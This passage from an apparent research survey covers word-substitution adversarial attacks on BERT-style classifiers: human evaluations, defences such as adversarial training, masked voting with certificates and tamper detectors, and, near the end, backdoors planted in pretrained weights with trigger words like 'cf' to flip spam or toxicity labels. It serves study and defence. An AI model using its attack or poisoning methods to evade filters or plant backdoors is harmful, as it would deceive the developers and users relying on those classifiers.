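Li, Ma and colleagues mixed 100 original texts with 100 texts altered by BERT-Attack, for both IMDB and MNLI, and had three annotators label them. Garg and Ramakrishnan ran a similar test of BAE and TextFooler on three sentiment datasets. The table gives the share of texts that people labelled correctly, averaged over the three datasets for BAE and TextFooler.

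| Attack | Originals | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack, IMDB | 91% | 85% |
| BERT-Attack, MNLI | 90% | 70% |
| BAE, replacing words | 93.1% | 84.7% |
| BAE, replacing and then inserting | 93.1% | 81.8% |
| TextFooler | 93.1% | 81.4% |

With 100 texts of each kind, the six-point fall on IMDB could be chance, but the 20-point fall on MNLI is too large to be. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the MNLI fall to how people wrote the dataset. A hypothesis usually shares many words with its premise, so changing one of those words makes the relation between the two sentences harder to judge.

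Both teams also asked for ratings on a five-point scale. The annotators gave altered IMDB texts 3.9 for meaning and the originals 4.1, but such ratings are noisy for long texts. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), crowdworkers compared pairs of identical IMDB reviews and rated their similarity only 4.13 out of 5.

Garg and Ramakrishnan also found a problem with automatic checks. The attacks usually use the Universal Sentence Encoder to check that meaning is preserved. By this measure, texts with both replaced and inserted words were closer to the originals than texts with replaced words only, but people labelled the texts with insertions less accurately.

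### Rating one substitution at a time

The most severe criticism comes from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They suspected that people comparing two long texts that differ in a few words don't look at the details, so they showed crowdworkers only the changed word, either alone or in an 11-word fragment. The crowdworkers rated whether the change preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

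They tested four attacks on BERT classifiers for AG News and Yelp, with 100 substitutions from each attack in each format. PWWS, the only attack not described earlier, takes its replacement words from WordNet. The table gives the results for words shown in context. Five workers rated each of these substitutions.

| Attack | Average rating (1–7) | Rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
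| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS scored 3.83 when workers saw the words alone, much higher than when they saw them in context. WordNet's synonyms are often related to the original word in a sense that doesn't fit the sentence. Chiang and Lee found the same problem in 26,600 replacements by PWWS, of which only 20% matched the sense of the original word.

Most altered texts contain several substitutions, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every one of them is. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

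p(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of substitutions that people accept. Suppose that 10% of an attack's texts change one word, 20% change two and 70% change five. With TextFooler's q of 0.24:

| Words changed | Share of texts | Chance that all are valid | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.24 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.24² = 0.058 | 1.2% |
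| 5 | 70% | 0.24⁵ = 0.0008 | 0.1% |

The total is 3.6%, or 0.8% with BERT-Attack's q of 0.07. Using the actual numbers of changed words, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid, slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's, hence their headline claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that it therefore overestimates the share of texts that are entirely valid, because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. But it would underestimate that share if valid substitutions cluster in certain texts. In the extreme case, where 24% of texts contain only valid substitutions and the rest contain none, the true share is 24%, however many words the attack changes. Most of TextFooler's successes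 would still be invalid.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the sentence. Hauser and colleagues then added a warning that used this example.

### Stricter limits on the replacement words

If the attacks succeed mainly by changing the meaning, they should fail more often when limited to replacement words closer in meaning to the originals. Hauser and colleagues required each new word's vector to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word's. The TextFooler software they used already has this limit.

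| Attack | AG News: success before | With the limit | Yelp: success before | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 85.0% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 16.4% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

TextFooler's high success rate depends partly on how its software checks similarity. It compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so small changes can add up and move the text away from the original. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original instead, the success rate fell to 25.0% on AG News and 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for whole texts reduced it further, to 7.5% and 11.1%.

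In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of the text. They required an average of 4 ("agree"), and TextFooler scored 3.28. In one altered review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers then used people's ratings to set new minimum similarity scores of 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker.

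| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, new limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Success, original TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success, new limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop in attack success comes from the limit on words. Without it, success returns to between 53% and 87%, while dropping the grammar check changes success by less than two percentage points. A stricter limit improves the quality of the texts only on average. Hauser and colleagues object that Morris and colleagues' limits exclude many changes that people accept, because some valid replacements have low similarity scores. The share of texts with a valid adversarial version may therefore be higher than 5% to 15%.

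### Training on loose synonyms and taking a vote

Hauser and colleagues also argued that a classifier should at least be trained on the kind of replacement an attack may use. Their defence needs no adversarial examples.

1. During fine-tuning, the program uses gradients to find up to 40% of the words in each text that matter most to the classifier. It leaves out function words.
2. It replaces each one with a random word above the similarity limit, and favours less similar words because attacks do too. The chance of picking a word is proportional to one minus its similarity, so of two candidates with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, it picks the second 80% of the time.
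3. The classifier trains on the original and the altered texts together.
4. When the finished classifier receives a text, the program makes eight copies, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each (again sparing function words), adds up the logits and outputs the label with the highest total.

The next table gives accuracy on unaltered texts and the success rates of two attacks under the 0.5 word limit.

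| Classifier | AG News: accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Yelp: accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 94.6 | 85.0 | 20.7 | 97.3 | 90.5 | 49.5 |
| Trained on replacements | 94.8 | 52.4 | 18.6 | 97.1 | 29.8 | 16.5 |
| Trained on replacements, with voting | 93.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 96.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 |

The training step took five and a half hours on AG News, compared with 160 hours for a method that generates adversarial examples during training. TextFooler's success rate against models trained with the slower method was lower on AG News (34.5%) but higher on Yelp (59.5%), where Hauser and colleagues stopped that training early to save computation.

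Word counts help explain why the training step works. On AG News, the words TextFooler removes occur a median of 736 times in the training set, compared with 18 for the words it inserts, so part of its success comes from using words the classifier has hardly seen. The words BERT-Attack inserts are much more common, with a median of 344, and the training step helps less against it on this dataset.

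The results with voting are less convincing because Hauser and colleagues ran the attacks on the classifier without the vote, then checked how many of the altered texts the vote corrected. A real attacker would query the whole system and could search for texts that fool it even with the vote. They acknowledge this and expect such an attack to be difficult, but did not try it.

### How much meaning an attacker has to keep

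Requiring each word to keep its meaning is stricter than requiring the text to keep its label. One of BERT-Attack's examples changes the premise "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". The hypothesis is that all of the rooms have balconies, and the change moved the classifier's answer from contradiction to neutral. A rater could reject the substitution because "many" doesn't mean "some", but it gives no reason to stop calling the pair a contradiction.

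Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 participants read short reviews, some altered by one of nine attacks, and judge whether each was positive or negative. Participants also judged whether a computer had altered the text and, when shown the original beside it, how well the altered version kept the meaning.

| Texts | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning kept (1–4) |
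|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

People labelled 71.1% of BERT-Attack's texts correctly, which is far above the estimate of less than 2% from the word ratings, but guessing alone would get half of them right. If people label intact reviews correctly 88.8% of the time and guess on ruined ones, about 54% of BERT-Attack's texts are intact. If the ruined texts instead suggest the opposite sentiment, about 77% are intact. Under either assumption, a large minority of its successes are not adversarial examples, but the majority probably are.

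All three attacks that use masked language models did worse here than TextFooler. This contradicts Garg and Ramakrishnan's check, in which people labelled BAE's replacements more accurately than TextFooler's texts. The share of words changed doesn't seem to explain it, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between that share and how often people gave the right label.

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that a text people misread or distrust is no threat, since fake news and phishing have to work on human readers. Whether they are right depends on the attacker's aim. Morris and colleagues mention illegal copies of documents, whose readers know someone has altered the text and don't care. An abusive post can also remain abusive when it reads oddly.

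An attacker can also pick the best altered texts by hand, so an attack can be useful even if most of its results are poor. For *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), five annotators labelled each altered text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed on the original label. On average over the attacks, they discarded 86% of the altered film reviews from SST-2, 87% of the altered texts from RTE and 96% of those from the Quora question pairs. Someone who generates ten altered film reviews can therefore expect to keep one or two usable adversarial examples.

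People also find it hard to fool a classifier while keeping a text's meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers who replaced words by hand fooled the classifier about half the time. Other workers judged that only 58% of those texts kept their sentiment, so about 29% of the attempts both fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment.

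### Later evaluations

Later studies disagree widely, partly because they test different tasks and text lengths. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) has the worst result. Its attack uses RoBERTa to propose words and can also delete words, and it changed the classifier's answer in over 99% of cases. In a 2024 competition, human judges found that 7% of the attack's texts preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all the judged texts came from attacks on a RoBERTa fact-checking classifier that had been hardened against attacks. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning had scored the attack's texts 0.84 out of 1 for that task and classifier. Meaning is especially hard to preserve in fact-checking, since replacing a single name or date can make a true claim false.

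In July 2026, Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge texts altered by their label-only attack and four earlier ones. It gave the correct label to 91.5% of the original MR sentences and to between 61% and 66% of the altered ones, depending on the attack. On AG News, they report higher scores for the altered texts, at 75% or more. GPT-4o is an imperfect substitute for human judges, because the alterations may make it misclassify texts too.

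Other results favour the attacks. *PromptRobust* (2023) tested altered instructions to LLMs, using settings tuned to preserve their meaning. Five volunteers found at least 85% of the altered prompts acceptable. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) found that people had trouble spotting synonym replacements in scientific papers, even when they knew the paper contained some. A few changed words are easier to miss in a long paper than in the reviews of at most 50 words that Dyrmishi and colleagues used.

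### Adversarial examples are common but hard to hit by accident

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, asked what share of all possible rewordings fool a classifier. They gave each replaceable word up to five synonyms and allowed changes to at most a quarter of the words. For each text X, they define

PR = (rewordings of X that the classifier labels correctly) / (all rewordings of X)

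A text can have too many rewordings to test them all, so 5,000 were drawn at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of ln(2/0.005) / (2 × 0.025²), or about 4,800, is enough to put the estimate within 0.025 of the true value with 99.5% probability.

Their own search found an adversarial example for 89.9% of the IMDB reviews that BERT had classified correctly, changing 4.5 words on average. Yet PR was above 0.9 for 90.7% of reviews, meaning that BERT correctly classified more than nine in ten random rewordings of each of these reviews. Random changes seldom produce the adversarial examples that a deliberate search finds, so the same classifier can do well on varied ordinary text and still fail against such a search.

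If a text has ten replaceable words with five synonyms each, it has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million. Even if only 1% of them fool the classifier, that is about 600,000 versions, and an attacker can use the classifier's scores to guide the search for one.

Yang and colleagues could test every combination of a few word changes on 200 texts per dataset. BERT withstood every change of up to three words in 61.5% of IMDB reviews. On SNLI's short hypotheses, it withstood every change of up to four words in only 6.4% of cases. These figures depend on the synonym lists, which they built automatically and did not have people check, so some of the rewordings that changed BERT's prediction may also have changed the correct label.

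## Defending classifiers against word substitution

Developers can defend a classifier against word substitution by training it on the kind of input an attack produces. They can also defend it when a text arrives, by hiding some of the words at random so that the attacker's chosen combination no longer works, or by checking the text for signs of tampering.

### Adding attacked texts to the training set

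Retraining classifiers on altered texts brought only modest gains in the TextFooler and BERT-Attack papers. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) got larger gains from the same idea in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on original texts and versions altered by TextFooler, then ran TextFooler against the new classifier.

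| Dataset | Ordinary BERT: accuracy | Under attack | Retrained BERT: accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.2 | 16.9 | 85.6 | 34.6 |
| SST-2 | 93.1 | 39.8 | 92.6 | 48.8 |
| IMDB | 92.4 | 12.4 | 92.2 | 34.2 |
| MNLI | 84.0 | 11.3 | 82.3 | 33.4 |

Under attack, the retrained classifier still misclassifies more than half of the texts in every dataset, because the training set is fixed while the attack adapts. Attacking the training texts again on every pass would help, but Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, point out that this takes a lot of computation. TextFooler needs 1,134 queries for an average IMDB review, so one pass over the 25,000 training reviews would take about 28 million runs of the classifier.

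### Shifting the embeddings instead

Searching for real words is slow because the program has to try them one by one. A training program can shift the embeddings directly and use the gradient to find the most harmful direction. This is adversarial training in its usual form:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

Here X stands for the text's embeddings, δ for the shift, ε for the largest shift allowed, y for the correct label, L for the loss and θ for the classifier's weights. For each batch, the program works as follows.

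1. It computes how the loss changes with the embeddings and moves them a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss.
2. If the total shift exceeds ε, it scales the shift back to that size.
3. It repeats these two steps t times.
4. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the shifted embeddings.

The shifted embeddings usually match no real word. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess which synonyms an attacker will use.

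In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that the usual limit ε on the shift to the inputs, about 0.01, was much too tight. They removed it from an existing method, FreeLB, to make FreeLB++. Each step adds at most α to the shift, so t steps limit it to tα. Accuracy on unaltered texts was highest with 5 steps, and accuracy under attack was highest with 30. Beyond 30 steps, the shifted inputs probably stop resembling the original text. Each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, so training with 30 steps takes roughly 30 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

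Li, Xu and colleagues also ran the first broad comparison of defences under common rules. An attack could try at most 50 replacements per word and change at most 30% of the words in an AG News story or 10% in an IMDB review. The altered text had to have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. No defence had access to the attacker's list of synonyms. Two of the defences act at prediction time. *SAFER* (2020) classifies many copies of a text in which random synonyms replace some of the words. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RanMASK, which hides random words instead. The table shows the accuracy of BERT classifiers.

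| Defence | AG News: no attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: no attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
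| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |

FreeLB++ slightly improves accuracy on ordinary texts and is the best defence on IMDB. On AG News, it is the best defence against TextFooler, but six of the ten other defences beat it against BERT-Attack, so the paper's claim that it has the highest accuracy on attacked texts is too broad. Even with the best defence, attacks still succeed on about half of the texts.

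A defence's test results can depend heavily on whether it knows the attacker's synonyms. When Li, Xu and colleagues let SAFER use the attacker's synonym list, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%. Earlier papers had often tested defences this way, but a real attacker doesn't publish a list, and one who uses BERT's suggestions doesn't have a fixed list.

### Training against several attacks at once

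Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, on three kinds of model that score texts instead of labelling them: retrievers, rerankers (which put the retrieved passages in order) and reward models (which grade a chatbot's answers). Failure is easy to define for all three, because an irrelevant passage or a bad answer should never outscore a good one.

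The attacks edited a bad text one step at a time, for up to 512 steps, until it outranked its competitors. One attack took its replacement words from ModernBERT. It turned the second half of a passage about trees into sentences about coffee, roots and muscles, and after 113 swaps a BERT-based retriever ranked the passage first for a question about whether caffeine is a narcotic. The attack did not have to preserve the passage's meaning, so these success rates can't be compared with those for classifiers.

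For each training text x, Tamber and colleagues added a penalty of the form max(0, s(x′) − s(x))², where x′ is an altered version of x and s is the model's score. The penalty is zero unless the alteration raised the score. They tried four kinds of alteration, separately and then combined: misspelled and shuffled words, token swaps chosen by gradient, inserted sentences, and shifted embeddings. None of the training used a masked language model's swaps, so the results for those swaps measure how well the protection transfers to a new attack.

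| Model | Masked-model swaps: success | Average steps needed | Inserted sentence: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, ordinary | 100% | 34 | 31.2% |
| Retriever, combined training | 100% | 44 | 10.4% |
| Reranker, ordinary | 93.8% | 88 | 21.1% |
| Reranker, combined training | 92.4% | 116 | 0.3% |
| Reward model, ordinary | 99.3% | 49 | 2.3% |
| Reward model, combined training | 97.0% | 83 | 0.03% |

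Training on several attacks together almost entirely stopped the inserted-sentence attack on two of the models. Word swaps chosen by a masked language model still succeeded nearly every time, though they took longer. Training on a single attack gave little protection against others. A retriever trained only on gradient-chosen swaps was about as easy to fool with an inserted sentence as one without this training (30.2% against 31.2%), and a reranker trained only on inserted sentences became slightly easier to attack with misspellings and shuffled words.

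Training slightly raised average search quality for the retriever and reranker and lowered the reward model's accuracy by 0.4 points. The combined training took 20 hours on one H100 processor for the retriever, which is the size of BERT-base, and 40 hours on four H100s for the reranker.

Tamber and colleagues also warn that weak attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. When they gave the search fewer candidates and only 128 steps, the trained retriever's advantage looked much larger than it did under the full search. In ordinary use, reward models face an opponent that can make many attempts, because the chatbot in training keeps adjusting its answers to whatever earns a high score. When an LLM judge compared chatbots trained with hardened and ordinary reward models, it preferred the answers from the hardened one in about 46% of comparisons and the others in 39% to 43%, so hardening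 helped slightly.

### Voting over masked copies

RanMASK masks words in the input at random, which hides some of the attacker's substitutions. An attack usually depends on several substitutions together, so hiding a few of them often restores the correct classification.

1. The developer fine-tunes the classifier on texts in which [MASK] replaces a fixed share of the words, chosen at random each time. BERT and RoBERTa cope well with this because they learned to read such texts in pretraining.
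2. When a text arrives, the program makes many copies, masks a different random set of words in each, and classifies them all. The label with the most votes wins.

The vote also allows a certificate, which is a guarantee that no change to up to d words can alter the label. Suppose a news story has h = 40 words and the program masks 90% of them, so that each copy shows k = 4. An attacker replaces d words. If a copy happens to hide all d of them, it is identical to a copy of the original text, and the classifier gives it the same vote. The attacker can therefore influence only the copies that show at least one replaced word. Their share is

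Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one replaced word, Δ is 10%, since each copy shows 4 of the 40 words.

Let p be the share of the original text's copies that vote for the correct label, Δ the share of copies the attacker can influence, and β the share of correct votes among those copies. In the worst case the attacker turns all of those correct votes into wrong ones, so the correct label keeps at least p − βΔ of the votes. If this is above one half, the attacker cannot change the label. The table gives the remaining share for two values of β, with p = 0.95.

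| Words replaced | Copies showing at least one (Δ) | Votes left, β = 0.95 | Votes left, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 28% | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| 5 | 43% | 54.4% | 52.3% |
| 6 | 49% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The story has a certificate for five words. With six, the guarantee fails, although an attacker might still not find six words that work.

Zeng and colleagues set β equal to p because the two were almost the same when averaged over randomly chosen positions. But an attacker doesn't choose positions at random, and copies that show a text's most telling words are probably right more often than average. Only β = 1 covers every choice. Setting β to p or to 1 gives the same answer here, but the results differ when the vote is closer. At p = 0.6, β = p allows Δ to reach 17%, while β = 1 allows only 10%, so some of the published certificates may be too generous.

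### What the certificates cover

These are Zeng and colleagues' results with RoBERTa. The last column gives the largest number of words for which at least half of the test texts have a certificate.

| Dataset | Words masked | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Certified words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2 | 1 |
| AG News | 90% | 91.1 | 5 |
| SST-2 | 30% | 92.4 | 1 |
| SST-2 | 70% | 83.3 | 2 |
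| SST-2 | 90% | 49.6 | none |

A news story contains many words that indicate its topic, so four or five visible words are often enough to classify it. The sentiment of a review may depend on one word, which heavy masking usually hides. Very short texts are also hard to certify, and a two-word text can never be certified.

The guarantee is real, but it covers only five words, while BERT-Attack changed 15.4% of the words in AG News stories on average, or about seven words in a typical story of 43. The calculation also assumes that the altered text has as many words as the original, so it doesn't cover attacks that insert words, as BAE can. The certificate holds for every replacement, including "hate" for "love", so a classifier with a certificate for a review must keep its answer even when the change reverses the review's meaning.

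The guarantee is expensive too. The program classifies 1,000 copies to choose the label and 5,000 more to estimate p, then uses a 95% confidence lower bound on p. In Valdes Gonzalez's cost measurements, RoBERTa classified a million AG News stories for about $10. At 6,000 runs per story, the same job would cost about $60,000.

SAFER's certificate covers only replacements from the defender's own synonym table. Interval methods track the range of values each layer could produce under any allowed substitution. Bouri and Saoud describe them as computationally demanding and overly conservative, and Zeng and colleagues say they are hard to scale to networks as large as BERT. Bouri and Saoud's alternative applies to three older or less common designs, but not to transformers. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank search results.

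### Why a vote can look stronger than it is

In practice, a developer might use 100 copies and no certificate. Zeng and colleagues tested this version against real attacks, combining the outputs for the copies either by counting votes or by averaging logits. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 15.8% for plain RoBERTa, 42.7% with averaging and 55.1% with votes. Under BERT-Attack, the corresponding figures were 26.7%, 30.0% and 41.1%.

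Part of the advantage of voting comes from confusing the attacker. If nearly all copies vote the same way, replacing one word barely changes the count, if at all, so a search guided by scores gets stuck. This effect is largest when the defence itself gives the least protection. When Li, Xu and colleagues masked only 5% of the words, which gives almost no certified protection, accuracy under TextFooler was 68.6% with votes but 21.5% with averaged logits. An attacker who knows about the vote can use a label-only attack, which neither team tried. Both teams recommend averaging when measuring a defence, though voting may well help in practice against attackers who use the standard tools.

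Random masking works less well on short reviews. With 30% of the words masked, about half of the copies of an SST-2 sentence may still contain all the attacker's substitutions. Zeng and colleagues therefore used a masked language model to choose which words to hide, giving words with a low probability in context a higher chance of being masked. Accuracy under BERT-Attack rose from 11.4% to 22.8%, but accuracy on unaltered texts fell by about two and a half points.

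### Finding the replaced words

A detector tries to recognise altered texts so that they can be sent to a person or handled differently. Bao and colleagues added a second output layer to BERT that labels each text as altered or not. When it detects an attack, the program replaces rare words and some others with random common synonyms and classifies the text again. Accuracy under TextFooler rose to 66.0% on MR, compared with 34.6% for plain retraining, and accuracy on unaltered texts didn't fall. But the detector was trained on TextFooler's output, so this test doesn't show how it handles an unfamiliar attack.

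*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a replaced-token discriminator has already learned to spot words that another model put into a text. It uses the large ELECTRA discriminator without further training and doesn't need any attacked texts.

1. The discriminator gives every token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The program masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
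3. It queries the classifier twice, with the original text and with the masked one, and notes the confidence in the label that the classifier gave the original text. The score is the squared difference between the two values.
4. If the score exceeds 0.09, which means that the confidence moved by more than 0.3, the program reports an attack.

In one example, the classifier labelled a news story about an e-mail scam as science and technology with 97% confidence. An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier switched to world news with 54% confidence. The discriminator's top choices included most of the replaced words. When those choices were masked, the classifier returned to science and technology with 96% confidence. World news therefore fell from 54% to at most 4%, so the score is at least (0.54 − 0.04)² = 0.25, well above the threshold.

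The discriminator doesn't have to find every replacement. In a story about Olympic cycling it missed most of them, but masking the few it found was enough to restore the right label with 98% confidence.

The next table compares RTD-Guard with three other detectors on attacks against a BERT classifier. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and measures the change in the classifier's confidence. GradMask masks the words with the largest gradients, so it needs the classifier's weights. WDR deletes each word in turn, which takes one query per word. The table gives the percentage of attacked texts each detector caught when allowed to flag 10% of unaltered texts, and the time each took on 2,444 AG News stories.

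| Detector | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BAE | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BAE | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 82.4 | 65.0 | 84.6 | 62.1 | 78 |
| GradMask | 95.4 | 90.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 168 |
| WDR | 96.5 | 91.4 | 97.6 | 95.9 | 384 |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 35 |

Across three datasets and four attacks, RTD-Guard was the best or joint best detector in 11 of 12 cases. FGWS does badly against BAE because it looks for rare words, and BAE's masked language model tends to propose common ones. RTD-Guard detects BAE as well as TextFooler, even though BAE's replacements come from a model much like the one that trained the discriminator.

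Zhu and colleagues attribute the lead over GradMask to what each method masks in an ordinary text. The largest gradients fall on words that carry the meaning, such as "dull" in a review, and masking them shifts the classifier's confidence and causes a false alarm. The discriminator mostly picks names and rare words, which matter less for the label. Deleting the suspicious words, or letting a masked language model replace them, worked about as well as masking them. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) also detects attacks by masking words. It measures how far a text's vector moves, and reports that the vectors of attacked texts move about twice as far as those of ordinary ones.

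The false alarms are a bigger problem than they look in the table. If one post in a hundred is an attack, then in every 10,000 posts a detector that flags 10% of ordinary posts will flag 990 of them, along with about 98 of the 100 attacks. Only 9% of the flagged posts would be attacks, and a moderator would have to read the rest unnecessarily. RTD-Guard also needs a discriminator trained on the language of the text, and Zhu and colleagues warn that it may fail on multilingual input.

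They did not test the ELECTRA-based detector against an attacker who knows about it. All the attacked texts came from searches that tried to fool only the classifier, but the ELECTRA discriminator is public, so an attacker could also check each replacement against it. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) found that attacks targeting the detector itself lowered the accuracy of three other detectors, including FGWS and WDR, by 20 to 71 points on average, depending on the dataset. A simple check of the classifier's confidence recovered much of the loss.

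## Backdoors hidden in downloaded pretrained weights

Nearly all developers build their classifiers from a pretrained checkpoint that someone else made, so an attacker who distributes a modified checkpoint may affect every classifier trained from it. The modification can be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare word. The attacker can then add the trigger to a text instead of searching for a rewording that fools the classifier. The classifier works normally on other texts, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

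BERT-Attack has to search again for every text, while the same trigger works on almost any text.

### Why fine-tuning leaves a backdoor in place

If none of the developer's labelled examples contains the trigger, the fine-tuning loss doesn't depend on how the classifier responds to it, so training doesn't directly penalise the backdoor. The backdoor fades only when learning the new task happens to change the weights it relies on.

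Fine-tuning hardly changes many of the weights. The embedding of a token that almost never occurs in the labelled texts gets almost no gradient, and the lower layers also change little. A backdoor can therefore remain after fine-tuning, along with the rest of what the encoder learned in pretraining.

### A backdoor for one known task

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, altered the weights of BERT-base and then fine-tuned it on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would. They chose five rare letter strings, including "cf" and "bb", as triggers for the label that someone evading a filter would want: "positive" for film reviews, "not toxic" for social media posts and "not spam" for emails.

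They tried the attack with two levels of knowledge. In one case the attacker had the same dataset that the user would fine-tune on, and in the other only a different dataset for the same kind of task, such as IMDB reviews when the user had SST-2. They measured the label flip rate:

LFR = (texts with another true label that the classifier gives the attacker's label when the trigger is present) / (all texts with another true label)

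If 400 negative reviews contain the trigger and the classifier labels 398 of them positive, the rate is 99.5%. The table gives results for the most durable of the three methods compared. Scores on normal text are accuracy for SST-2 and F1 for the other tasks.

| User's task | Attacker's data | Flip rate, clean BERT | Flip rate, altered BERT | Normal text, clean BERT | Normal text, altered BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
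| Film reviews (SST-2) | Same dataset | 4.2 | 100 | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | IMDB | 4.2 | 100 | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| Toxic posts | Same dataset | 7.3 | 100 | 80.2 | 79.3 |
| Toxic posts | Another dataset | 7.3 | 96.7 | 80.2 | 80.7 |
| Spam (Enron emails) | Same dataset | 0.4 | 57.8 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| Spam (Enron emails) | Another dataset | 0.4 | 60.5 | 99.0 | 68.8 |

On SST-2 the altered BERT loses only 0.6 points on normal text, so a user would have no reason to be suspicious. One negative review called a film "lifeless", and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being positive. Adding "cf" before "lifeless" raised the probability to 100%. The position of the trigger made no difference. The attack also worked with the names of five technology companies as triggers, which suggests that a company could make sentiment classifiers favour its own name.

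The spam results are much weaker. Kurita and colleagues inserted 30 trigger words into each email, compared with one in each film review, but flipped only about 60% of the labels. They think this is because spam contains very clear signals, such as repeated offers of quick riches, that compete with the trigger. When the attacker had access only to a different spam dataset, F1 on normal emails fell to 68.8, which any developer would notice.

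Fine-tuning settings also affect how well the backdoor works. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the top of the range that Devlin and colleagues recommend, reduced the flip rate on SST-2 from 100% to 65%. Using smaller batches as well reduced it to between 50% and 63%, depending on the attacker's data. Larger updates overwrite more of the pretrained weights, including the altered ones. These settings are a poor defence because they also lowered a clean BERT's accuracy by two points.

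### Backdoors in the lower layers

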